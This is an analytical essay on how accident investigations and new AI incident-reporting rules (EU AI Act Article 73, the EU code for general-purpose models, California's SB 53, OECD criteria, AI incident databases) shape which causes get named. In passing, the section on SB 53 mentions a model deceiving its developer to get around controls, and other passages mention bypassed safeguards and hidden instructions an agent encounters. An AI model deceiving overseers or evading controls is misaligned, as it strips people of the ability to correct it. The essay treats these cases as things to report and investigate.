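Staff may skip steps in a manual, add their own or not use it, and surveys suggest that many organisations seldom use a set method. The 2012 report acknowledges that the manuals' broad approach can become considerably narrower in practice. The eight manuals therefore show what organisations told investigators to look for, but not everything the investigators found.

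The study also did not compare the causes that people found under different manuals. It collected no finished reports, and comparing them would have been difficult anyway because all eight manuals used the same type of model. To test whether the model changes the findings, similar people would need to apply at least two types of model to similar accidents. The first principle is a plausible interpretation of the manuals, but the study did not test it. Some evidence from coded reports also suggests that the formal method makes little difference.

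Ludwig Benner's 1985 study, as summarised by Hollnagel and Speziali, rated 14 accident models and 17 investigation methods used by American government agencies. Benner had assumed that each agency started with a model and based its method on it. He found that this was true in some cases, but in others the method had determined the model, or a traditional form of analysis had determined both. Changing what investigators believe about accidents may therefore have little effect if they keep using the same methods.

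This makes forms worth reading closely, especially new ones. Companies and governments are now writing the first incident rules for AI, and those rules will probably influence what engineers treat as a cause before most of them have investigated a serious incident.

### The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems

Most current documents on AI incidents cover reporting and give much less instruction than an investigation manual, but each one implies who will look for causes and what counts as a sufficient explanation. Each also sets a reporting threshold that excludes many failures before anyone asks about their causes. The shop whose agent refunded 400 orders would almost certainly have had nothing to report under any of the laws below, because nobody was hurt and a refund agent isn't a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act.

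The EU AI Act treats systems for jobs such as scoring loan applicants as high-risk. *Article 73*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's online edition of the Act, requires providers to report any serious incident their high-risk systems "directly or indirectly" led to. A provider is roughly the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* explains that serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. Serious damage to property or the environment also counts.

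The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, requires the provider to investigate its own system, including a risk assessment and corrective action, and to cooperate with the authorities. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is a sensible protection, since a provider that patches its model may destroy the only version that failed.

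The provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later. The article does not list the kinds of cause the provider should consider or mention management, budgets or release dates. The only causal link it requires anyone to establish is between the AI system and the harm.

In an invented case, a bank uses a vendor's credit-scoring system, which wrongly rejects several hundred applicants who trained abroad. The vendor had dropped a test on such applicants to meet a launch date, and the bank had halved the staff who checked rejections. The vendor investigates, finds that the training data contained too few foreign qualifications, retrains the system and reports this as its corrective action. It has shown the link between the system and the harm, assessed the risk and applied a remedy. It could also report the dropped test and the staff cuts, but Article 73 does not specifically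 require it to, and it has little authority to question the bank's staffing.

In Rasmussen's terms, the vendor stopped investigating because a cure was available. The purpose of the rules encourages this. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* adds that the accountability falls on providers and, to a degree, on users. A company can take quick action without knowing why it dropped a test.

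The draft form has five sections, starting with administrative information and details of the system. The guidance also explains how Article 73 fits with reporting duties under other EU laws, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In finance, for example, only incidents that involve fundamental rights require an additional report under the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. Discriminatory loan decisions like those in the invented case would require one.

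Other parts of the Act do cover management. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and an authority could use this requirement to ask who approved the launch. But the EU has deferred the main duties for high-risk systems, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for these systems are too demanding and argues that the deferral only gives Brussels more time.

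Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Its practical effect in the meantime is unclear, because it covers only high-risk systems and most of the rules for those systems do not yet apply.

### The EU code for general-purpose models

The draft guidance does not cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Their developers have a separate duty to report serious incidents and can show they meet it by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission has published a separate form for these developers, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* reported.

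The code is the closest of these documents to an investigation manual. A developer that signs it agrees to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. Its report has to include the chain of events, the harm, the model involved and a root cause analysis. That analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Developers also have to report related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses. If they lack any of this information, they have to record that, so a reader can at least see where missing information ended the search.

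A chain of events, contributing factors and failed safeguards together make a complex linear accident model, the type that Lundberg and colleagues found in all eight manuals. The scope is narrower than in the manuals, because the items for causal analysis concern what went into the AI model, what came out and what should have stopped it. "Factors" could include a decision to shorten safety testing, but a team working through the list would more naturally look for a prompt and a filter.

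Management appears in a different part of the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains Commitment 8, under which a developer must assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk:

- oversight
- ownership
- support and monitoring
- assurance

The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, under the supervision of its management bodies, and promote a healthy risk culture. An investigator would need to examine these matters to explain why a safeguard was weak. But the developer's safety framework describes who is responsible for what, while the list of contents for the incident report doesn't include resources or supervision, so an investigator would have to think of comparing the two documents.

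Reporting deadlines also influence the search. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer then updates its report every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

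The inquiry therefore ends a fixed time after resolution. If "resolved" means that the harm has stopped, a quick patch starts the 60 days, even if no one understands how the weakness arose. act legal also says one would expect the form to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official could mistake a first guess at the cause for a conclusion.

### California, the OECD and a research proposal

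California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires much less information about causes. Developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. One kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

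None of these is a cause in the sense used in accident investigation. The reasons an event qualifies concern the legal definition, not how the event happened. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance, including how they identify and respond to such incidents. But the reporting duty ends when the developer files the report, and the law doesn't require anyone to investigate further.

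The common reporting framework of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is meant to help governments compare incidents across borders. It gives them 29 criteria for describing incidents in the same way, covering the harm, the people affected, the economic context, the data, the model and its task. "Economic context" mainly means the industry and business function in which the system was used, rather than commercial pressure. A government could learn from such records that hiring tools cause more incidents than translation tools, but it would learn little about why one company released a hiring tool before it was ready.

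The Commission wants to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's work, according to A&O Shearman. This would make European reports easier to count and compare. But if the shared categories leave out a cause, reporting forms in more countries would have no field for it, and officials there couldn't count it.

Among these documents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 research proposal by Ezell and colleagues, is the most helpful for tracing a failure inside an agent. It sorts possible factors into three groups: system factors, such as the model's training data; contextual factors, such as hidden instructions the agent encounters while working; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted. To tell these apart, investigators would use activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools.

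Investigators may stop at "cognitive error" for the same reasons they stop at "operator error". It is hard to trace causes through a language model, as it is through an operator, and "the agent misunderstood the request" is a familiar explanation that many readers will accept. The system factors encourage investigators to go at least one step further, to training. But none of the three groups specifically covers the decisions of the people who chose the data, set the deadline or approved the release.

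| Document | Who investigates | Evidence and causes requested | Management and commercial decisions | What ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, in cooperation with authorities | Link between system and harm; risk assessment; system kept unaltered until authorities know | Not mentioned; other articles cover management duties | Corrective action and a complete report |
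| EU code of practice | The model's developer | Chain of events, inputs, outputs, failed safeguards, near misses | Not listed for incident reports; Commitment 8 covers responsibilities and resources | Final report within 60 days of resolution |
| California's SB 53 | No investigation required; the developer reports | Date, description, why the event qualifies, any internal use | Not in the report; large developers publish a governance framework | Filing the report |
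| OECD framework | No investigation required; the submitter describes the incident | Harm, people affected, data, model and task | Industry and business function, but not the decisions behind a release | Completing the record |
| *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | Investigators who request records from developers and deployers | Logs, documentation and tools; system, contextual and cognitive factors | No separate category | No stated rule |

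### Old models for new systems

Rules for AI incidents arrived within a few years of the products, rather than the twenty years Hollnagel and Speziali described, but they use older accident models. The EU code calls its causal work "root cause analysis", which is also the name of a method that Hollnagel and Speziali judged suitable only for loosely coupled, tractable systems, because investigators must be able to trace events backward and trust that removing the cause will prevent a repeat.

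By their definition, a large language model isn't very tractable. Developers know how they trained it but only partly understand how it produces a particular output, and they may change it during an investigation. An agent that can spend money or run code without approval also leaves little chance to catch an error before it has consequences.

Not every AI incident needs a systemic method. An engineer could trace the refund agent's mistake to a misplaced file without understanding the inside of the model. The code may also use "root cause analysis" loosely, as many people do, since it calls for several contributing factors rather than a single cause. The mismatch matters more when a failure depends on how training, instructions, tools and users interact. A developer could then find and block the prompt that triggered the failure, but the model could still fail in the same way when someone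 rewords it.

The first report should arguably be short, because these rules are meant to alert authorities and a short form that companies fill in is better than a long one they avoid. Crash-reporting rules for driverless cars likewise produce notices that investigators may follow up. But a short first report is only enough if someone then carries out a fuller inquiry. Both EU regimes assign that inquiry first to the company whose product failed, and SB 53 does not assign it to anyone.

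Authorities can ask questions that aren't on their forms. In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Officials reading a developer's safety framework could ask who was responsible for the risk in question, how many staff that person had and whether anyone had asked for more time before the release.

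## What finished investigation reports name as causes

Manuals and reporting forms set out what investigators should look for. To learn which causes investigators go on to name, researchers have counted the causes in finished reports. Cedergren and Petersen did this for 35 railway reports, which were all those that three Scandinavian investigation boards issued in 2008 and 2009 except reports on trams, subways and general themes. All three boards are permanent, independent of the industry and meant to prevent accidents without assigning blame.

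### Thirty-five railway reports

The two researchers went through the analysis section of each report and picked out every sentence that named a cause, splitting a sentence if it named several. They counted anything the report treated as necessary for the accident but not enough to produce it alone. This took in far more than the handful of "direct" and "underlying" causes that reports usually list. Their instructions described four kinds of cause:

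- a departure from what should have happened, such as a fault or a broken rule
- pressure, such as a shortage of time or money
- ambiguity, such as a misunderstood message
- a condition in which nothing went wrong but which still contributed

They then assigned each sentence to the micro, meso or macro level.

| | Board A | Board B | Board C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Formal investigation method | Yes | Yes | None |
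| Average pages per report | 44 | 24 | 13 |
| Sentences naming a cause | 1,043 | 398 | 135 |
| Median per report | 78 | 33 | 6 |
| Micro level | 72% | 68% | 78% |
| Meso level | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Macro level | 4% | 5% | 3% |

To check the coding, a person new to the project coded about a third of the reports. The two coders agreed on 80 percent of the sentences they picked out as naming a cause. For the sentences both had picked out, they chose the same level 96 percent of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Deciding which sentences named a cause was harder than choosing their level, as Rasmussen would have expected.

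The percentages measure how much attention the reports gave to each level, not how much each level deserved. One sentence about an unclear rule for level crossings may matter more than ten about a brake, and nobody knows what the right share for the macro level would be. Cedergren and Petersen argue that failures at the micro level are often symptoms of problems at higher levels, but they base this on earlier safety research, not on their own count.

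### Whether the investigation method mattered

The three boards' distributions of causes are close, although their methods differed. Boards A and B each used a formal method consistently, while board C told the researchers that it had "no specific method". Cedergren and Petersen concluded that formal methods have little influence on which levels get the most attention. This result conflicts with the simplest form of the principle that what you look for is what you find, which predicts that boards with different methods will name different kinds of cause.

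They pointed to the investigators' backgrounds instead. Most investigators had been train drivers, maintenance technicians, traffic controllers or similar, and no board had a specialist in regulation or government. People with this experience can recognize a bad brake but may never have sat in a meeting where managers set a maintenance budget.

The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to widen investigations with a better manual. It is weaker evidence against the principle itself, because the comparison was between having a written method and having none, not between different accident models. The formal methods were MTO analysis, a timeline method called STEP, and an analysis of deviations and barriers. All three lead investigators to arrange events in order and look for departures from the norm. Board C's investigators had no manual, but they still had assumptions about how accidents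 happen, and these seem to have been much the same. In all three countries, about three-quarters of the causes named were departures from what should have happened. A fair test would need a board that used a systemic method, and none of these boards did.

The explanation based on investigators' backgrounds has a similar weakness. Investigators at all three boards had mostly technical or operational experience, so the study had no board with a different mix of backgrounds for comparison. Other things the boards had in common could explain the pattern equally well. None had more than four dedicated railway investigators, all aimed to finish within 12 months, and evidence at the track is easier to get than evidence about a ministry. The researchers interviewed only two people from each board, in 2010, after the boards had issued the reports. Studies that give one accident to analysts from different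 professions test the effect of background more directly.

The boards also differed greatly in how much they reported, which the percentages don't show. About 4 percent of board A's 1,043 sentences were macro-level, or about three per report, while board C had about one for every two reports. A reader interested in regulation would learn much more from board A's reports, even though the two distributions look alike. The formal method may have helped, but board A also had more staff than board C and could call on specialists it shared with its other branches, such as aviation. Three boards are too few to separate these influences.

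### What hospitals recommend and what they carry out

Hospital investigations show a similar concentration close to the event. In *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014) examined 55 investigations at a Swedish university hospital, which 23 commissioning bodies had ordered between 2008 and 2010. They sorted the 289 resulting recommendations by level, then asked the commissioning bodies, or their successors, what had happened to 254 of them.

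The levels in the hospital study differ from those in the railway study. A department could carry out a micro-level recommendation by itself. A meso-level recommendation had to involve another department or the hospital's management, and a macro-level one had to involve someone outside the hospital. A ward's staffing could therefore be micro-level, while a similar matter at a railway company would be meso-level.

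Of the 254 recommendations, 175 were at the micro level, 72 at the meso level and 7 at the macro level. The hospital had acted on 113 (45 percent), of which 82 (73 percent) were at the micro level. Wrigstad and colleagues conclude that a recommendation is more likely to be carried out if it is "close in space" to the event. Their data support this only weakly, since the hospital acted on 47 percent of the micro-level recommendations and 42 percent of the meso-level ones. Most of the recommendations it carried out were at the micro level mainly because investigators had proposed more of them. Only the macro level had a clearly lower rate, with one of seven recommendations carried out, but seven cases are very few.

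Their other finding, that action has to come soon, before the managers change, has better support. A new chief medical officer, who had taken over after the investigations, knew of only 3 of the 29 that the office had ordered. Newly appointed heads of department knew of 6 out of 41. The hospital had no proper record of what it had done about the recommendations, so even the 45 percent is based largely on what people remembered or could look up. Managers had also made changes without any recommendation after 19 of the 50 events discussed. One department started a regular training course, which a manager described as completely independent of the investigation.

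Investigations took between 12 and 150 working hours, but the teams did not look more widely when they spent longer. Of the 25 measures the hospital carried out after the shortest investigations, 21 were micro-level, compared with 20 of the 24 it carried out after the longest.

Wrigstad and colleagues blame the linear accident model in the method Swedish hospitals had used since 2005, and they cite the 2009 study of manuals. As at the railway boards, however, people without the method produced much the same results. *The inside of a paradigm* (Wrigstad, 2018), a doctoral thesis that brings together four studies, also covers 87 investigations by a regional office of the healthcare regulator over 20 years. In 26 of them the regulator demanded more than the healthcare provider had offered. Of its 34 extra demands, 22 were at the micro level, 10 at the meso level and 2 at the macro level. The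 pattern stayed the same through several changes in the law. Wrigstad interviewed eleven of the regulator's investigators, and all had learned the work by doing it, without a particular method. Almost all came from healthcare, and one manager described giving orthopaedic cases to someone who had worked in orthopaedics.

The national study in the same thesis covered the 90 most recent cases from all six of the regulator's regional offices, from late 2015 to the spring of 2016. Of the 313 proposed measures, 84 percent were at the micro level, and only two reached beyond the healthcare provider. In 43 of the cases, a short report by a senior doctor had replaced the usual team investigation. Micro-level measures made up 86 percent of the proposals in the short reports and 83 percent in the full investigations.

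Wrigstad explains this by saying that ten years of using one method had taught everyone to think in its terms, even when they weren't consulting the manual. That may be right, but a simpler explanation, based on Rasmussen's third stop rule, is also possible. A head of department who writes the report can change routines immediately, but only in their own department, so nearly all the available cures are local. This doesn't fully explain why the regulator, which had wider powers, also asked mostly for local measures. But the regulator was responding to the hospitals' own reports, and it closed 70 of the 90 cases without asking for anything more. Individuals could make a difference. For example, one head of unit made 5 of the 15 requests for a more complete investigation and ordered both site visits.

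### Broad recommendations from narrow analyses

Investigators may address recommendations to the macro level even if their reports say little about it. On the Swedish railways, the investigation board regularly sent recommendations to the safety authority, which regulates the industry. Cedergren (2013), in *Implementing recommendations from accident investigations*, studied the authority's replies to 105 recommendations from 2004 to 2011. Recipients had completed the recommended action in 12 percent of cases, begun it in 43 percent and planned it in 27 percent. In the remaining 18 percent, they had neither done nor planned anything. The authority replied about six months after each report, so the 12 percent figure is a poor guide to how many actions were eventually completed. Cedergren didn't assess whether the actions worked.

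The 19 recommendations that led to no action are more informative. The authority turned down nine because they fell outside the recipient's legal powers, and ten because they seemed irrelevant or described something that already existed. In one case, railway carriages had rolled away because staff had not secured them. The staff did not know the site well, and the infrastructure company's safety plan did not mention that the track sloped. The board recommended that the authority make sure train operators' safety systems would detect whether staff were competent. The authority answered that it always checked this when certifying operators, and it changed nothing.

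The authority's checks had not prevented the incident, so they may well have needed changing. But the board could not say what to change, because it had analysed the staff and the companies and hardly looked at how the authority did its checking. According to Cedergren, several of the ten recommendations had this gap. An investigation that stops at the meso level can still address a recommendation to the macro level, but the recipient can easily dismiss it.

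### What AI incident databases are built from

Researchers who count the causes of AI failures mostly have no finished investigations to read, so they use three public databases: the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC (a repository of AI incidents and controversies), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that the first two draw mainly on news and trade media and that editors review each entry. The OECD's monitor automatically groups news articles about the same event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that the monitor processes articles in a four-day window, so a later article about an old incident can create a second entry.

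In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the three databases into a set of 9,001 incidents and matched 1,901 of them with the companies' filings to American investors. The companies involved had reported fewer than 2 percent.

An entry is therefore usually a journalist's account of an event, often written without access to the company's records. When researchers code its cause, they are classifying that account. The coders in the railway study instead read the conclusions of people who could examine the train and question the staff.

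### Which causes the coding schemes allow

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database's fields for causes are optional. One of the database's schemes, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, records technical causes. Another scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, is used by a separate tracker built on the same database. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes it as sorting causes by entity (whether a human or an AI was responsible), intent (whether the outcome was intended) and timing (whether the cause arose before or after release). Under that scheme, a mislabelled training image and a manager's decision to cut safety testing could get the same three codes.

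Some researchers classify incidents using their own categories. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two coders sorted 874 incidents by the kinds of failure that software developers had mentioned in interviews. This is a sensible way to check whether developers worry about the right things, but the counts depend on which kinds of failure the developers had thought of.

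Records can also lead coders to change their scheme. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents, starting from an existing list of engineering failures. So many incidents involved the way people had used a system that they added categories for use, ending with 14 kinds of failure in four groups. Most incidents involved failures of use, which the coders had not begun by looking for. This counts against the strongest version of "what you look for is what you find". But the finding still depends on the source, because a reporter can see that someone made a fake video and usually can't see why the software allowed it. Li and colleagues say that public data did not let them examine a system's components or controls.

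The largest of these studies seems at first to contradict the railway results, because a reader could conclude from it that most of the causes lay with management. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They attributed 779 to human, organisational and contextual failures in deployment, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failures and 59 to the handling of private data.

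The categories within the 779 incidents suggest otherwise. Three of them account for 771: violating the norms of a setting (398), breaking laws or rules (227), and design that encourages too much trust or makes a system seem human (146). The other 8 cover everything else in the group, including inadequate oversight. For example, Snap's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and the researchers classify this as a violation of norms. That label describes what was wrong with the product in that setting, but not who at Snap approved the release or what testing they had seen.

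Jiao and colleagues also used a stop rule in their coding, but unlike most investigators, they stated it. They assigned each incident one failure, the one most directly involved in the harm. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school in the Baltimore area mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The coders recorded a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded, and wrote that the severity came from this procedure. The missing check does not appear in their totals, though a rule that allowed several causes would have counted it too.

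Coders find it harder to agree on why something happened than on what happened. On a sample of 150 incidents, Jiao and colleagues report an alpha (a measure of agreement between coders) of 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, and they treat their results on failures as provisional. Coders disagreed most over closely related categories, such as violating a norm and breaking a rule, so the combined total for such categories is probably more reliable than the split between them. Allmendinger and colleagues had two Claude models code types of risk, not causes. The models agreed closely, with a kappa (a measure similar to alpha) of 0.88 to 0.90, and the main model reached 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. The human comparison is the more useful check, because two models from one company may share mistakes.

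### What press reports leave out

Journalists can report some organisational decisions, such as launching a product without asking for consent, because the results are visible from outside. Others, such as shortening a testing schedule, can go unnoticed outside the company. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents from AIAAIC, derived its categories from the cases and included the organisations responsible. It attributes many incidents to poor organisational decisions and to breaches of the law. It also reports that causes involving internal processes were missing or underrepresented, because developers and the organisations using AI disclosed so little.

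Ezell and colleagues give a more technical example. Developers often train models on ratings from people who follow written instructions, and those instructions can introduce a bias. A news story may show that a model is biased, but only the developer's records could connect the bias to the instructions. Press coverage also favours sudden events. Jiao and colleagues note that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to report, so the databases will underrepresent such cases.

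Two studies of engineers' own incident reports show that better access to records solves only part of the problem. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 failures in systems made of several AI components. Each had a documented root cause analysis, either from an open-source project or from a company's anonymised reports. Two researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds by which connection between components had failed, with a kappa of 0.84. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 incidents in services that run AI models for customers, with a kappa of 0.89 on a sample of 31. These coders had far more technical detail than anyone working from newspapers, and they agreed more closely on causes than Jiao and colleagues did. But the inference study allowed only four root causes: failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the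 model, and operations. If an engineer had entered a wrong setting because a manager rushed the release, the coders would have recorded a configuration failure.

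## What investigators say limits their work

Counts of causes in finished reports show where investigators stopped, but not why. In two Swedish studies from 2010, researchers asked investigators directly. For *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, Rollenhagen, Westerlund and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 108 investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. For *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 investigators in depth. Six worked in healthcare, four in road transport, and three each in railways, shipping, nuclear power and the agency that supervises workplaces.

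Investigators can report only the limits they have noticed and are willing to mention, and they may follow a stop rule for years without thinking of it as a rule.

### Whether investigators feel pressure

Most of the 108 investigators thought their investigations were free from pressure to go in a particular direction. The interviews seem to contradict this, since they revealed a wide range of factors that led investigators away from the ideal of basing remedies on causes. Most of these factors were more like the organisational conditions behind accidents than like flawed thinking.

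Both results can be true. Most people asked about pressure probably think of a manager who wants a certain conclusion. An investigator who has three days and no access to board papers doesn't feel that kind of pressure, but won't find out what the board decided. An investigator who leaves out an expensive proposal because the hospital turned down the last two may not feel that pressure either.

Interviews are better at uncovering such limits. In their 2012 report on the same project, Lundberg and colleagues say the investigators never talked explicitly about strategies for getting proposals accepted. The researchers inferred them from descriptions of everyday work. This avoids some of the weakness of self-report but leaves more to the researchers' interpretation, which may have been influenced by their own argument, made a year before the interview study came out, that people find what they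 look for. The 22 interviews also can't show how common any of the limits are.

Most of the 108 investigators who answered the questionnaire thought upper management had a relatively strong influence on safety. Yet around 70 percent of the causes named in the Scandinavian railway reports were at the micro level. The comparison is loose because the questionnaire also covered other sectors, but it suggests that when investigators leave management out, it isn't because they think it unimportant.

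Respondents differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. But Korolija and Lundberg, cited by Reiman and Rollenhagen, found that investigators had no shared meaning for the term, which makes these answers harder to use. One investigator may be thinking of a nurse who misread a label, another of the staffing that left her alone on the ward. Two respondents could therefore give different answers even if they agreed about what causes accidents.

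### Time, staff and facts

The 108 investigators considered staffing rather scarce, and many organisations use investigators who also have another job. Investigators also made little use of their organisations' existing risk analyses and audits. These documents can show that managers knew about a weakness before the accident, so a team that skips them misses some of the easiest evidence to get at the meso level. Investigators spent comparatively little time proposing remedies and had poor support for doing so. This fits the eight manuals, which give little guidance on remedies.

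Most respondents also believed that carrying out an investigation improves safety whatever its results. They may be right, but the belief is convenient for investigators and gives them less reason to check whether the remedies worked.

More recent evidence on time comes from *Closing investigations* (2025), for which Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts in England, the organisations that provide hospital and mental health care. They asked about a national policy on serious incidents that the NHS introduced in 2010 and phased out in 2023. The policy's stated aim was learning, and it told investigators to look for weaknesses in systems. It also gave them 60 working days to complete all but independent investigations. The regulator and the bodies that commissioned the care tracked late reports. A member of one patient safety team described the attitude as "it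 needs to be green as opposed to anything else", where green meant complete.

Staffing made the deadline harder to meet. The policy required an investigation whenever harm was severe enough, so trusts could not predict when they would need investigators and often lacked the capacity. Investigations depended heavily on individual investigators, whose skills varied and whose training was unreliable. The interviews took place while the NHS was replacing the policy, which may have made it easier to criticise. The deadlines are set out in the policy document, however, so the evidence for them does not depend on interviewees' memories.

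Some facts never reach an investigator. At a workshop for the Swedish project in 2010, participants described intercity trains around Stockholm with unlocked doors, which late passengers open to jump aboard as the train pulls out. The doors stay unlocked partly because of an EU rule about doors that have a handle and a footstep. Passengers do this every day, and staff rarely report it because it is so common, although people have died. Drivers slow down when they notice someone, and conductors pull people in or off. An investigator who relied on incident reports would learn of the occasional death, but not of the daily rescues or how much they depend on having enough staff on the train.

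### Proposals that the recipient will accept

In the accounts of the 22 investigators interviewed, many investigations stopped at what the researchers call "preventable causes", meaning causes for which a practical remedy was available at the time. The availability of a remedy is Rasmussen's third reason for stopping.

According to the 2012 report, the choice of remedy also depended partly on how easy it was to think of something concrete. An investigator from shipping asked how anybody would know what to do if the recommendation was to "raise the safety culture". Ben Hutchinson, who summarizes safety research, reports that the remedies investigators chose tended to be easy to understand and already known to work.

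Investigators also anticipated objections. Lundberg and colleagues identified four reasons why recipients resisted proposals, and 18 strategies for dealing with them.

| Why the recipient resists | Strategies found | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money | 7 | Demand the change whatever it costs; leave out expensive proposals; put a price on each proposal |
| Safety has low priority | 5 | Propose something weaker; propose less; address somebody else; mention that the press can read the report |
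| The recipient does not keep to the legal minimum | 2 | Rely on the recipient to accept the proposal; suggest measures beyond the minimum |
| The recipient wants good reasons | 4 | Explain the proposal carefully; discuss it with the recipient; know the right people |

Some of these strategies keep the original proposal on record. If an investigator prices a new ventilation system and the company declines to buy it, readers of the report can see what the company turned down. One investigator thought unaffordable proposals were worth repeating in report after report, since the recipient might eventually change its mind.

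Investigators also drop or scale back proposals that they expect to be refused. In one case, they thought a limit of 30 km/h was justified throughout a built-up area but proposed it only for a shorter stretch because they did not expect drivers to accept it. A reader of that report would conclude that only the shorter stretch was dangerous.

Lundberg and colleagues accept that it can be sensible, in a single case, to concentrate on what one has the power to investigate and fix, but they worry about the combined effect across many cases. Causes that nobody investigates or fixes do not enter accident statistics in the same way, and organisations use those statistics to decide what to look at next. The counts of recommendations at the Swedish university hospital may already contain this effect. If investigators there left out proposals they expected management to refuse, the large share of micro-level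 recommendations partly reflects what they thought management would accept.

All of this comes from the investigators. The researchers did not interview the recipients but suggest that a further study should. Recipients might well describe the same refusals differently, judging by the Swedish railway authority's replies.

### Methods and experts

According to Hutchinson, none of the 22 investigators named poor methods as a constraint. Their methods may have been good enough, or people may rarely notice the accident model they work with, in which case an interview is a bad way to find out about it.

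Many organisations had no particular method for investigating accidents. *Accident investigation* (Dien, Dechy and Guillaume, 2012) describes a survey that an ESReDA working group carried out in 2001, mainly by questionnaire. The group approached about 150 organisations, and 49 from 15 European countries took part. Of these, 69 percent had an internal procedure, instruction or rule for investigating accidents, but only 20 percent recommended a specific method. A procedure may cover little more than whom to call and when to report. Respondents named 14 methods, eight of which came up only once, and some of the 14 were not methods for investigating accidents.

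Only nine organisations mentioned expertise in human behaviour and reliability as a criterion for appointing an investigator. The question was about selection criteria, so the others may still have had investigators with this expertise, but an organisation that doesn't look for it will mostly get it by luck.

These figures are about 25 years old and come from an unrepresentative sample. Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and France supplied three-quarters of the responses, and 27 of the 49 respondents were public authorities. Organisations that take investigation seriously were probably more likely to reply, so the true figures may have been lower. Dien and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they had seen little evidence of significant improvement since. They also thought better methods would not be enough, because an analyst's position in the organisation influences how far the analysis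 goes.

### Looking for blind spots in two workshops

The 2012 report ended with an open question: how can an organisation find the "black spots" in its own investigations, the matters that it cannot investigate, or can investigate but not fix? Woltjer, Lundberg and Josefsson (2020), in *Identifying 'Investigative Blind Spots'*, offer a procedure for this. They developed it with LFV, the Swedish air traffic control organisation, and had used it three times, some years apart. An investigative blind spot is an organisational condition that regularly keeps some matter out of investigations, recommendations or fixes. The Method for identifying Investigative Blind Spots has four steps:

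1. **First workshop (five hours).** A facilitator introduces the theory. The investigators then brainstorm about which parts of the organisation affect their work, and with what consequences. Only after that does the facilitator show them a set of discussion cards, 16 at the time, each with a heading and a few examples of a known problem.
2. **Homework (a few hours over the following week or weeks).** Alone or in pairs, the investigators rate the cards by how strongly they would advise the organisation to work on them. For the cards they rate highest, they write down real examples and suggest what to do.
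3. **Second workshop (five hours).** The group rewrites, merges or splits cards in the light of the homework, ranks them again and thinks of specific activities to deal with the most important ones.
4. **Seminar.** The investigators present the results to managers and others responsible for safety, and discuss when to repeat the exercise and with whom.

Several of the cards match limits identified in the Swedish interviews and questionnaire, such as resistance to recommendations and the staff available. Others cover the investigators' own habits, including "Focusing on what one understands oneself" and "Focusing on what one can find facts/information about". One card, headed "Transitioning from analysis to recommendations: the stop rule", prompts investigators to discuss openly what Rasmussen said they usually leave unstated.

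A set of cards is also a list of what to look for, so it can create blind spots. Holding the brainstorm first lets investigators raise problems that the cards leave out, and they can rewrite the cards afterwards. But most participants were investigators. Safety assessors joined the third round, and including managers and the recipients of recommendations was still only an idea for later. If the main obstacle is a budget decision that no investigator knows about, neither the brainstorm nor the cards will reveal it.

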